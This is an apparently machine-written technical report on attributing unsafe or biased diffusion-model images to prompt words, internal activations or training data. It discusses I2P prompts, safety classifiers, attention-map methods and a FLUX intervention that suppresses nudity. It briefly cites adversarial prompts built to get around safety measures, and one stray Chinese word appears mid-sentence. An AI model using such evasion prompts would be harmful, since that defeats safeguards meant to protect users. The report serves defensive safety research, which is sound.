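# Attributing Harmful Image Generations to Prompt Words, Internal Features or Training Data

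## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what it means to explain an output

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image all work this way. In this report, "diffusion model" also includes flow-matching models, a newer variant trained with slightly different math. Developers train these models on millions or billions of captioned images, many of them collected from the web. These collections contain pornography, gore and lopsided portrayals of people, and the models can reproduce all of this, sometimes when the user didn't ask for it.

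Fixing a model that產生 harmful images requires working out where those images came from. A word in the prompt may have caused the harmful content, a pattern in the model's activations (the vectors its layers compute while generating the image) may carry it, or it may come from the training images. Each possible source has its own methods of investigation, several of them borrowed from research on language models, and all of these methods depend on how the model generates images.

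### From prompt to picture

The software first splits a prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each word in this prompt is common enough to be a single token. A text encoder then turns each token into a vector. The encoder is a separate, pretrained network, and developers usually keep its weights fixed while training the image network. According to *DiTailed* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, with the language model T5. Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model instead. All of these encoders mix information between tokens, so the vector for "doctor" also contains some information about the words before it.

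Most of these models do all their noise removal on a latent, a grid of numbers smaller than the image, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. Stable Diffusion is based on this design, and later models have largely kept it.

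Training fits the image network to a single task. Each training step takes a captioned image, picks a noise level at random, adds that much noise to the latent and has the network predict what was added. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z_t = a_t\,\mathcal{E}(x) + b_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ is its caption, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the image's latent, and $c$ is the set of vectors that the text encoder makes from $y$. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution. The noise level is $t$, and a fixed schedule determines $a_t$ and $b_t$, which set how much image and how much noise go into the noisy latent $z_t$. The network is $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images, captions, noise and noise levels. Training images affect the finished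 model only through this formula. Each image changes $\theta$ slightly many times during training, and the model keeps no record of which image caused which change.

Flow-matching models can be described in the same way. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) mix the clean latent $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. They train the network to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Since $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$, predicting the velocity is equivalent to predicting the noise, but the loss weights each noise level differently.

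To generate the doctor, the program draws a latent of pure noise from a random number generator, whose starting value is the seed. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current latent. The sampler uses this prediction to estimate the clean latent, $(z_t - b_t\hat\epsilon)/a_t$, and then produces a somewhat less noisy latent for the next step. After the last step, the decoder turns the final latent into pixels in one pass. Fifty steps is common, though developers also distil models into faster versions that need only a few.

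Different denoising steps shape different aspects of the image. *SeFi-Image* (2026), which describes a recent open model, notes that layout and object identity usually settle before fine texture, so the model denoises a separate "semantic" latent slightly ahead of the texture. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes an older safety method that relies on the same order. The method steers the image away from unsafe content during generation, and if the steering begins late enough, the composition survives and only details change. An activation in an early step therefore affects the final image only through all the later steps, which reuse the same weights. A single pass of a language model has no close equivalent, which is the main reason to doubt that tools built for language models will work unchanged on diffusion models.

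### Guidance

The prompt also acts on the image through a second mechanism, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they dropped the conditioning information at random (a class label in their experiments, a caption in text-to-image models), so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

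$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect. At $s=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it amplifies the difference the prompt makes. Schramowski and colleagues give values up to 20 as typical. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w = s-1$.

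Guidance improves image quality but reduces variety, because samples concentrate around the images that fit the condition most distinctively. This could matter a good deal for bias. If the model associates "doctor" with men, amplifying the word's effect may well turn a modest majority of men into a large one. Ho and Salimans worked with labelled categories of objects and animals, so their experiments do not show whether this happens. Either way, any effect of a prompt word is measured at a particular guidance scale and could shrink or grow at another.

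### Two ways of taking in the prompt

The older design for the image network is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1 receives the noise level by addition inside its convolutional blocks and the text through cross-attention layers, most of them at the lower resolutions. In a cross-attention layer, each image position takes a mix of the prompt's token vectors, weighted by how well each token matches that position. Information flows only from text to image, so the text encoder computes the vector for "doctor" once, and every cross-attention layer uses that same vector at all fifty steps.

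Most recent models use a diffusion transformer instead. Esser and colleagues divided the latent into two-by-two patches, turned each patch into an image token, and put the image and text tokens into one sequence. With eightfold compression of each side, a picture 1,024 pixels square becomes 4,096 image tokens, far more than the prompt has. The model uses separate weights for text and image tokens but combines them through joint attention, in which any token can attend to all the others (*Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). Earlier diffusion transformers relied on cross-attention, but *TIDE* (2026) reports that most leading models now use joint attention. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) includes FLUX.1, Z-Image, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-Image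 in this group and distinguishes them from autoregressive image models, which build a picture from discrete tokens without this kind of denoising.

The move from U-Nets to transformers complicates attribution. In a U-Net, the token vector for "doctor" contains only information from the text. Under joint attention, the vector at that position changes from layer to layer and takes in information from the partly formed image, so by the middle of the network it no longer represents only the word. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a single vector that summarises the whole prompt and, together with the noise level, adjusts the computation in every block. Attention weights can't be used to trace this vector's influence to individual words. Much of the research on older models concerns the U-Net, and its results need to be checked again on transformers.

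### What it means to say that something caused the picture

Attributing an output to a prompt word, an activation or a training image means making the counterfactual claim that the output would have differed if that word, activation or image had been different. A complete claim includes the property of the output at issue, the alternative (for example, the word that replaces the original) and what stays fixed in the comparison, above all the seed.

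Suppose the prompt "a photo of a doctor" produces an image of a man in a white coat, and three researchers try to explain why it shows a man. The first keeps the seed, replaces "doctor" with "nurse", gets a woman, and concludes that the word "doctor" was responsible. The second keeps the prompt, finds a direction in the activations along which images of men and women differ, shifts the activations along it during generation, and also gets a woman. The third retrains the model on a dataset in which most images captioned "doctor" show women, and the new model also produces an image of a woman.

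The case is invented but plausible, and all three people are right, because each identifies a different stage of the same causal process. The training images shaped the weights, the weights and the prompt together produced the activations, and the activations produced the picture. The seed is a fourth correct answer, since a different one might have produced a woman with everything else unchanged. The most useful answer depends on who is asking, because a user can change the prompt but only the developer can change the training data. A finding about one of these does not automatically provide a fix for the other.

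An explanation based on retraining is also weaker than it looks if it relies on one image, because the same seed may produce a very different image after retraining. A fair comparison needs many images from both the old and new models.

If a simple classifier can predict the doctor's gender from the activations at some layer, then that layer contains information about gender. Attribution in this sense also requires altering that information to test whether the picture changes.

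Counterfactual tests can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same effect. In "a bearded male doctor", deleting "male" will probably change nothing, because "bearded" is still there, but it would be odd to conclude that "male" played no part. This problem is most extreme with training data. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) treats leave-one-out retraining, in which one removes a single example and trains the model again, as the exact form of data attribution. Retraining takes far too much computation for large models, so researchers approximate it with influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients. But even exact leave-one-out results might reveal little about the doctor. If the training data include a hundred thousand images of male doctors, removing any one of them leaves the picture as it was, even though the images can be decisive as a group.

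### An unsafe image and a biased model

A person can judge a picture of a mutilated body unsafe without knowing what else the model produces. Gender bias in pictures of doctors, by contrast, depends on the share of men among many pictures generated from the same prompt. A single picture of a male doctor isn't evidence of bias, since some doctors are men.

In an early demonstration of bias, Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "japanese body", "nigerian body" and so on for 50 countries. They generated 100 images per country with the same seeds and settings, then counted how many showed explicit nudity. For Japan it was more than 75%, compared with an average of 35%. This bias is visible only when the rates are compared across many images. The training data had a similar gap. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average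 of 22% across the countries. This is consistent with the training data causing the bias, but nobody had tested that by changing the data. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered out sexual images before training, showed a weaker form of the same bias. However, it also used a different text encoder, so the reduction can't be attributed to the filtering alone.

An explanation of an unsafe image has to account for a single event, the production of this picture from this prompt and this seed, while an explanation of a bias has to account for a probability. The seed plays no part in explaining a bias, because the program draws its noise from the same distribution whatever the prompt. Changing an activation so that the doctor in one image becomes a woman may have very little effect on the share of women across a thousand seeds. Park and colleagues use local attribution for a concept as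 it appears in one generated image and global attribution for the concept's probability across everything the model generates.

In practice, a prompt may also produce unsafe images only some of the time. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used one of their models to generate 16 images, each from a different seed, for each of 256 test prompts. None of the images was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, all were unsafe for 2%, and the result depended on the seed for the other 40%. For that last group, the prompt is at best a partial explanation of an unsafe image, so a test that changes a word has to hold the seed fixed or average over many seeds.

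### Measuring harm

Studies in this field generate images by the thousand, so classifiers do most of the judging. Friedrich and colleagues define the unsafe rate as

$$q_G(\theta;\pi) = \Pr_{p\sim\pi,\; y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid p)}\left[G(y)=1\right]$$

in which $\pi$ is a set of prompts $p$, $f_\theta$ is the model that turns a prompt into an image $y$, and $G$ is a classifier that outputs 1 for an unsafe image. The contamination rate of a training set is simpler, the share of its images that some classifier labels unsafe. An unsafe rate is therefore never a property of a model alone. It belongs to a model, a prompt set and a classifier together.

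The best-known prompt set is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", by Schramowski and colleagues. They chose 26 keywords for seven kinds of content (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, keeping up to 250 user prompts for each keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. The search matched keywords to pictures rather than to prompt texts, so most of the prompts look innocent. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them, and a filter for bad words would have caught almost none of the inappropriate images they produced. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced such images 39% of the time, with rates between 34% and 52% depending on the category.

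That figure dates from 2022, but newer models still produce unsafe images. Using their own prompts, Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the rate of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. They caution that this rise need not reflect weaker safeguards, since a model can score as less safe simply because it draws more realistically.

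The 39% also depends on the rule for counting images. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image if either of two classifiers flagged it. One was Q16, which covers a broad range of offensive content and errs on the strict side; they estimated its false positives at roughly 9%. The other was NudeNet, which detects body parts, but they counted only exposed genitals. *SHIFT* (2026) applies a wider rule to the same prompts, counting an image if it shows any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies.

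Many papers report the total number of NudeNet detections over all of I2P instead of a rate. Each detection is a body part, so one image can contribute several. The counts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Selective Amnesia* (2023) add up to 809, of which 424 are armpits, bellies and feet. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports 646 for the same model. The detector version and confidence threshold can both change the count, so a drop from one paper's baseline to another paper's result means very little. *Selective Amnesia* also notes that NudeNet often gets the gender of a body wrong, so separate counts for male and female bodies may be unreliable.

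LlavaGuard, a newer kind of classifier, is a vision-language model that checks an image against a written safety policy with nine categories, from hate and violence to animal cruelty and disasters. Friedrich and colleagues used it as their main classifier and then ran three others on the same images. The table shows what each one flagged among their 7.94 million training images and among 10,000 images generated by a model whose training set contained nothing that LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe. Nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial.

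| Classifier | Training images flagged | Generated images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 16.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.4% | 9.2% |

The classifiers' unsafe rates differ by a factor of two on the generated images and by a factor of ten on the training images. LlamaGuard-3 is by far the strictest on the training images but ties for the most lenient on the generated ones, so no fixed conversion would turn one classifier's rate into another's. The classifiers agree much more when comparing models. When Friedrich and colleagues compared models trained on full-sized sets with more or less unsafe material, all four classifiers gave the lowest unsafe rate to the model trained on the least unsafe material. An unsafe rate of 17% is not very informative on its own, but a rise from 17% to 21% under one classifier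 and one prompt set can be.

Bias needs a different instrument, because there is no flag to raise on any one picture. The usual approach is to classify many images by some attribute, such as apparent gender, and measure how far the resulting shares lie from a reference distribution. The fairness discrepancy is the Euclidean version:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \left\lVert\, \bar p - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[C(y)\right] \right\rVert_2$$

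with $\bar p$ the reference and $C(y)$ the classifier's probabilities for each group, averaged over the generated images $y$. If 80 of 100 doctors come out as men and the reference is an even split, the discrepancy is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}$, about 0.42. Zero means a perfect match.

The choice of reference is a judgement about what the pictures ought to look like. Against a profession that is 60% male, the same 100 doctors score about 0.28. The measure also ignores direction, so 80 women would score the same as 80 men against an even split. Pooling prompts can also bring the discrepancy to zero. If a model draws four in five doctors as men and four in five nurses as women, the two prompts together have a discrepancy of zero, so it has to be calculated separately for each prompt.

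## Attention maps that link prompt words to parts of the image

In a U-Net, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which computes a weight for each prompt token at each image position. Researchers can save these weights during generation and lay them over the finished picture as one heatmap per word. This takes a single ordinary run and no retraining. If a prompt unexpectedly produces a bloody picture, the heatmaps may suggest which word the blood is associated with, but attention weights alone can't establish whether that word caused it.

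### How cross-attention mixes the prompt into the image

At each cross-attention layer, the network multiplies the activations at the image positions by a learned matrix to get queries $Q$. It multiplies the token vectors by two other learned matrices to get keys $K$ and values $V$. In the notation of Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, the layer then computes

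$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at image position $i$. The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights at each position sum to 1. The output at a position is therefore an average of the value vectors, weighted by that position's row of $M$. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, and combines their results with another learned matrix.

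A heatmap shows $M$ and leaves out $V$, which can be misleading. Take one image position and three tokens, "photo", "doctor" and "smiling", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0 before the softmax. The weights are

$$\frac{(e^2,\; e^1,\; e^0)}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \approx (0.67,\; 0.24,\; 0.09)$$

Suppose the three value vectors have lengths 0.1, 1.0 and 0.5. Multiplying weights by lengths gives contributions of about 0.07, 0.24 and 0.05. "Photo" gets almost three times as much attention as "doctor" but contributes less than a third as much to the output. Even these lengths are only a rough guide to a word's effect, because contributions can cancel each other or point in directions that later layers ignore. Guidance makes the weights an even less reliable measure of the prompt's effect, since it amplifies that effect on the noise prediction without changing the weights at that step.

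Real models have tokens that behave much like the "photo" token. A position's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it, and the surplus tends to collect on a few uninformative tokens, which *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* calls attention sinks. In language models that accept images as input, *VisiPruner* (2025) found that sink tokens have high attention weights and unusually small value vectors.

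Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether sinks, the tokens that receive the most attention, matter to image generation. Using Stable Diffusion 3 and 553 prompts, they identified the most attended token at each denoising step and suppressed it. This changed the pictures about six times as much as masking the same number of random tokens, but the pictures still matched their prompts as well as before. Automatic estimates of human preference didn't fall either, although one did when they suppressed ten or more tokens.

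Language researchers had already argued for years about whether attention shows what influences a model's output. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detectors, traces the dispute to 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that one can alter a model's attention without changing its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter refined that claim the same year without overturning it. The speech study compared attention with the measured effect of interventions and found a positive correlation in one test setting (0.62) but no significant correlation in the other (−0.28). The same attention mechanism can therefore be a good guide to influence in one setting but not in another.

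### DAAM

*What the DAAM* (2022), by Tang, Liu and colleagues, introduced what became the standard way to build a map for each word. It uses attention weights, which were already available and easy to read. The researchers had considered measuring each word's effect directly, by changing the input or computing gradients. But in their pilot experiments even minor changes to the input produced very different images, and gradients would have required a separate backward pass through all the steps for every pixel.

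Their procedure, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), saves the weights for a token from every head of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. The deeper layers work at lower resolution, so DAAM enlarges each grid of weights to the size of the image by interpolation. It then adds them all up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} \tilde F^{(i)}_{t_j,\,k,\,\ell}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged grid for token $k$ at layer $i$, step $t_j$ and head $\ell$, and $D_k[x,y]$ is the token's total at pixel $(x,y)$. To make a yes-or-no mask, DAAM keeps the pixels where $D_k$ reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of its maximum. Because that threshold is relative, every word gets a highlighted region, however little attention it received. Tang and colleagues also scale each map in their figures separately, and note that a comma's map in one figure is weak in absolute terms.

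They validated DAAM in two ways on Stable Diffusion 2.0. First, they generated 100 images from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns, and annotators hand-outlined the object for each countable noun. The score was the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. On 80 common object classes, with $\tau = 0.4$, DAAM scored 64.8% for the ordinary captions and 60.8% for the swapped ones. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 20%, while a model trained to segment those classes scored 84% and 80%. The best earlier method that needed no labelled outlines scored 36% and 43%. DAAM's lead over that method shrank to between four and seven points when the test included all nouns. The maps were most accurate when they included every layer and every step.

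The second test covered other parts of speech. Human raters scored maps for 2,800 word-prompt pairs on a five-point scale, with three raters per pair. Tang and colleagues dropped every word that a rater considered too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Their average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored higher than numerals and adverbs.

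These results show that the map for "dog" usually falls on the dog, but not that the word "dog" caused the dog to appear there. Tang and colleagues also avoided offensive prompts and filtered out offensive images, so their validation contains no harmful pictures.

Tang and colleagues checked one finding by changing the prompt. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel, and the shed didn't look clean. They then held the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden". The shed turned grey and then wooden along with the shovel. Changing the word confirmed the influence suggested by the map, but only for a handful of example prompts. If violent or sexual adjectives behave in the same way, they could affect much more of a picture than the object they describe.

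They also found that when a prompt named two similar nouns, as in "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often drew only one of the two objects. Across 1,000 prompts, both objects appeared 52% of the time for similar nouns and 61% for dissimilar ones. The maps of similar nouns also overlapped about twice as much. Both objects appeared in at most 36% of the images with the most overlap, against more than 70% of those with the least. The overlap could reflect confused attention that causes the failures, but it could just as well be a result of them, since a picture containing only a giraffe has little else for the "zebra" map to highlight.

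Adding up the attention maps from all the steps hides when a word's attention settles. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept the maps for each step separate. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 30 steps on 60 prompts, with 16 seeds per prompt. They measured the spread of each token's attention by its entropy, $-\sum_i p(i)\log p(i)$, where $p(i)$ is the share of the token's attention at position $i$. Attention tended to start broad and shift a lot between early steps, then settle on particular regions. In a picture of a red apple on a wooden table, "apple" ended up on the fruit while "table" spread over the surface beneath it. Xiao and Legrady don't claim that this pattern extends to FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, and they warn that people may mistake such maps for proof of causation.

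### Editing a picture through its maps

Prompt-to-Prompt, a method by Hertz and colleagues, overwrites attention maps. It generates a picture from one prompt and saves the maps at every step, then generates a second picture from an edited prompt with the same seed. During the second generation, it replaces the new maps with the saved ones but keeps the new prompt's value vectors.

Starting from "lemon cake", Hertz and colleagues could change the kind of cake while keeping its shape and position. Using the same seed without the saved maps gave an unrelated layout. $M$ largely determined where things went, and $V$ determined what they were. But $M$ also had some effect on what appeared. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt and kept the saved maps in place for every step, the result was still a bicycle. For larger edits, they therefore stopped using the saved maps partway through,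 which works because the early steps fix most of the composition.

Multiplying the attention weights for "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" by a number between −2 and 2 made the ball more or less fluffy. An investigator could similarly lower a suspicious word's weights to see whether the harmful content fades, which is a gentler test than deleting the word.

Prompt-to-Prompt is good evidence that cross-attention maps, taken together, help determine an image's layout. It doesn't show that every bright patch on a DAAM map matters, because Hertz and colleagues replaced or rescaled whole maps. They worked with Imagen, a 2022 Google model that also took in the prompt through cross-attention.

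### Maps under joint attention

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention, in which the weights at each image position sum to 1 over all the text tokens and thousands of image tokens. A word's weight therefore depends partly on how much weight goes to the image tokens. In later layers, the map for "doctor" no longer reflects the word alone, because the word's vector also contains information from the image. A word can also influence a patch indirectly, through another token or another part of the image, and its map doesn't show these indirect effects. Attention between image patches may carry attributes that no word states, such as the doctor's gender.

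Joint attention also makes it difficult to map a word that the prompt didn't contain, because adding the word to the sequence would change the picture. In a U-Net, the keys depend only on the text, so one can calculate such a map. A technique called OVAM encodes the extra word, multiplies it by each layer's key matrix, and compares the result with the image's queries. *BiasMap* (2025) uses OVAM maps to look for social biases, which often involve words that users leave out. For example, one could take a picture generated from "a photo of a doctor" and map the word "woman" onto it.

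Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this by making attention one-way. They add a separate list of concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and process it with the weights the model already uses for text. The concept tokens attend to the image patches and to each other, but the image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays exactly as it was. At each layer, the concepts' outputs are

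$$o_c = \mathrm{softmax}\left(q_c\,[k_x; k_c]^\top\right)[v_x; v_c]$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are queries, keys and values, the subscript $x$ refers to image patches and $c$ to concepts, and the semicolon joins two lists. These outputs update the concept vectors before the next layer, just as the model updates its prompt tokens. To draw the maps, ConceptAttention takes the dot product of each patch's attention output $o_x$ with each concept's output $o_c$, applies a softmax across the concepts at each patch, and averages over layers.

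Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on two sets of photographs with outlined objects, ImageNet-Segmentation (4,276 images) and the 930 images in PascalVOC that contain a single class of object. For each image, they supplied the object to look for and a fixed list of background words. The table gives the mIoU for their method and several others.

| Maps | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class |
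|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0% | 76.5% |
| Raw text–image attention weights | FLUX | 59.9% | 54.8% |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 56.0% |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6% | 45.0% |
| Attention in a vision model | DINO | 69.4% | 64.3% |

The gap was wider on pictures with several classes of object, where ConceptAttention scored 51.4%, raw FLUX attention 27.0% and DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL 11.0%. Most of ConceptAttention's advantage over raw attention seems to come from comparing patches and concepts by their attention outputs. When Helbling and colleagues compared them by their value vectors instead, the score on ImageNet-Segmentation fell to about 30%. An attention output combines weights with values, so it contains information that the weights alone lack, much as in the worked example.

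### Why an accurate map doesn't prove causation

Helbling and colleagues designed ConceptAttention's concept tokens so that they cannot affect the picture. An accurate map for "blood" therefore shows where the model's activations resemble its representation of blood, but not which part of the prompt, if any, put the blood there. OVAM's maps of words that aren't in the prompt have the same limitation. Helbling and colleagues used real photographs, to which they added noise before passing them through FLUX, so no prompt had produced the objects that the maps found.

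The DINO row in the table supports the same point. DINO is a vision model that generates no images and whose maps don't depend on any word, yet it came within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. A high score means a model's internals contain good information about where an object is, and many vision models have that information.

DAAM maps can look convincing even for a word whose object is missing. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) ran DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageNet-Segmentation. The maps scored an mIoU of 65.7% when the word named the object in the picture, and still scored 59.5% when it named something absent, because they highlighted the object that was there. In a picture of a horse and a dog, the map for "sheep" highlighted the animals. The strength of the maps was more informative than their shape. Ranking them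 by strength separated present from absent objects with a score of 83, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but scaling a heatmap to its own maximum discards this information.

Bilgiç and colleagues blame the overlap between text vectors. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the average cosine similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was about 0.1, so no two names were fully independent. If a map depends roughly linearly on the text vector, then the map for "sheep" contains a scaled copy of the map for "dog". Removing the shared components lowered DAAM's score for absent objects by only half a point, so the overlap is probably not the full explanation. The scores also vary a good deal with the setup. Helbling and colleagues reported 47.6% and Bilgiç and colleagues 65.7% for the same method, dataset and generation of Stable Diffusion.

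A map can also highlight the wrong object when the right one is present. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2 as an image classifier. They added noise to a picture, had the model predict that noise under several candidate prompts, and chose the prompt with the smallest error. One picture showed a carrot next to an eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot and another object", the DAAM map for "carrot" highlighted the carrot. With "a purple carrot and another object", it highlighted the eggplant. The map also highlighted the object with the prompted colour when the objects had unnatural colours, so the effect didn't depend on carrots usually being orange.

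Fathi and colleagues attribute this to cross-attention itself. The text encoder may also contribute, since its vector for "carrot" probably already contains some information from "purple".

They also mapped where the model's reconstruction of the picture differed from the original. When the objects had their usual colours, the differences were concentrated on the eggplant whichever colour the prompt named, and when the colours were unnatural, they were concentrated on the carrot. Attention followed the prompted colour instead, so the attention map for "carrot" was a poor guide to where the model would change the picture.

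Anyone tracing a harmful region of an image back to a noun in the prompt could run into the same problem, because the noun's attention map may highlight whatever matches its adjective. But Fathi and colleagues studied existing pictures and didn't measure how often this happens during generation.

### Unsafe content in joint attention

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, applied attention analysis to harmful images and then intervened. They first measured how attention in FLUX.1 moved between groups of tokens, for each block of the network and each denoising step. For any two groups, they averaged the attention weights over every pair of tokens, so a large group doesn't score higher just for being large.

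FLUX.1's early blocks use separate weights for text and image tokens, and its later blocks use one set of weights for both. In the early blocks, most attention stayed within the text or within the image. The later blocks had much more attention between the two. There, attention linking text to image dominated for roughly the first three denoising steps, and then attention among image tokens took over. Yang and colleagues infer that unsafe content enters from the prompt in these first steps and that the image tokens then spread and refine it.

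The measurement gives only moderate support for that account. It averages over ten prompts and shows only where attention goes. "Dominated" also refers to the average pair of tokens. Because an image has many more tokens than a prompt, image tokens could receive most of the total attention even if the average text token gets more than the average image token.

Some further tests did interfere with the model. Adding noise to the text-to-text attention in the first block left the pictures plausible but no longer faithful to the prompt. Disrupting any one of the middle blocks had little effect because the others compensated, but removing a whole group of them at once broke the link between prompt and picture. Testing one block at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that none of the middle blocks matters.

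Their safety method starts by collecting examples of unsafe content from inside the model. They generate a few unsafe pictures, outline the unsafe regions automatically, and save the attention outputs at those patches. Two pictures were enough to get good results for nudity. During later generations, the method compares each patch's attention output $O_t(i)$ with the saved examples and marks the patches that are similar enough. It then changes the marked patches as follows:

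$$O_t(i) = (1-\alpha_t)\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda_t(i,j)\,a_t(i,j)\big)V_t(j) + \alpha_t\,\epsilon$$

In this formula, $a_t(i,j)$ is the attention score before the softmax. A factor $\lambda_t$ below 1 shrinks the scores between an unsafe patch and tokens outside the image, such as the prompt. The second term replaces part of the output with random noise $\epsilon$, but only during the early steps. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha_t$ to 0.999 for text-to-image generation, so in those steps the noise replaces almost all of what the patch would have received from attention.

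On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, the number of unsafe pictures fell from 207 to 40. On 1,039 prompts written to get around safety measures, it fell from 449 to 97. A score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions hardly changed. The detector was NudeNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.65.

Yang and colleagues also ran the method without the noise, using only the damped attention. The table shows the share of pictures that still contained the unwanted content. The nudity row uses the 1,039 adversarial prompts, and the other rows use 99 prompts each and a different automatic detector.

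| Content | Unmodified FLUX.1 | Without noise | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 43.2% | 39.4% | 9.3% |
| Blood | 68% | 46.2% | 33.3% |
| Weapons | 72% | 63.1% | 40% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 100% | 27.9% |

For nudity, damping the attention accounts for less than four of the 34 points. It has a larger effect for blood and none for the cartoon character Pikachu. Most of the effect comes from the noise, which wipes out what a patch has received from every source, including other image patches. The experiment therefore shows that the early activations at these patches strongly affect whether the final picture is unsafe. It is much weaker evidence that the content arrived there through direct attention to the prompt.

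It doesn't rule that route out either. Multiplying scores by a factor before the softmax flattens the weights without removing them, so some information from the prompt can still get through. Cutting the connection from text to image completely, and only at the marked patches, would be a better test. The method also isn't designed to identify which word was responsible. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the same procedure then works when the unsafe content comes from a picture the user has asked the model to edit. In that setting, damping the attention mattered more than the noise.

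They also tried a variant on gender bias, using saved examples for each gender and extra text vectors to strengthen the under-represented one. On a measure where zero means balance, the score went from −0.429 to −0.048 for 62 occupation prompts and from −0.556 to −0.071 for 13 education prompts. Before any correction, the difference in attention scores between the genders fit familiar stereotypes for "nurse" (0.119 towards women) and "software engineer" (0.107 towards men), but was close to zero for "doctor". Because the correction adds new information about gender to the model, its success shows that the balance can be shifted this way, but not what caused the imbalance.

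## Removing prompt words to see whether the harm disappears

Taking a word out of the prompt and generating the picture again can test what an attention map only suggests, that the word caused the harm. Leave-one-out attribution does this for each word in turn. The investigator generates images from the full prompt with a fixed list of seeds, drops one word, generates again with the same seeds, and compares the two unsafe rates. If $u(S)$ is the unsafe rate when the prompt contains only the words in $S$, and $N$ is the full set of words, the score for word $i$ is

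$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = u(N) - u(N\setminus\{i\})$$

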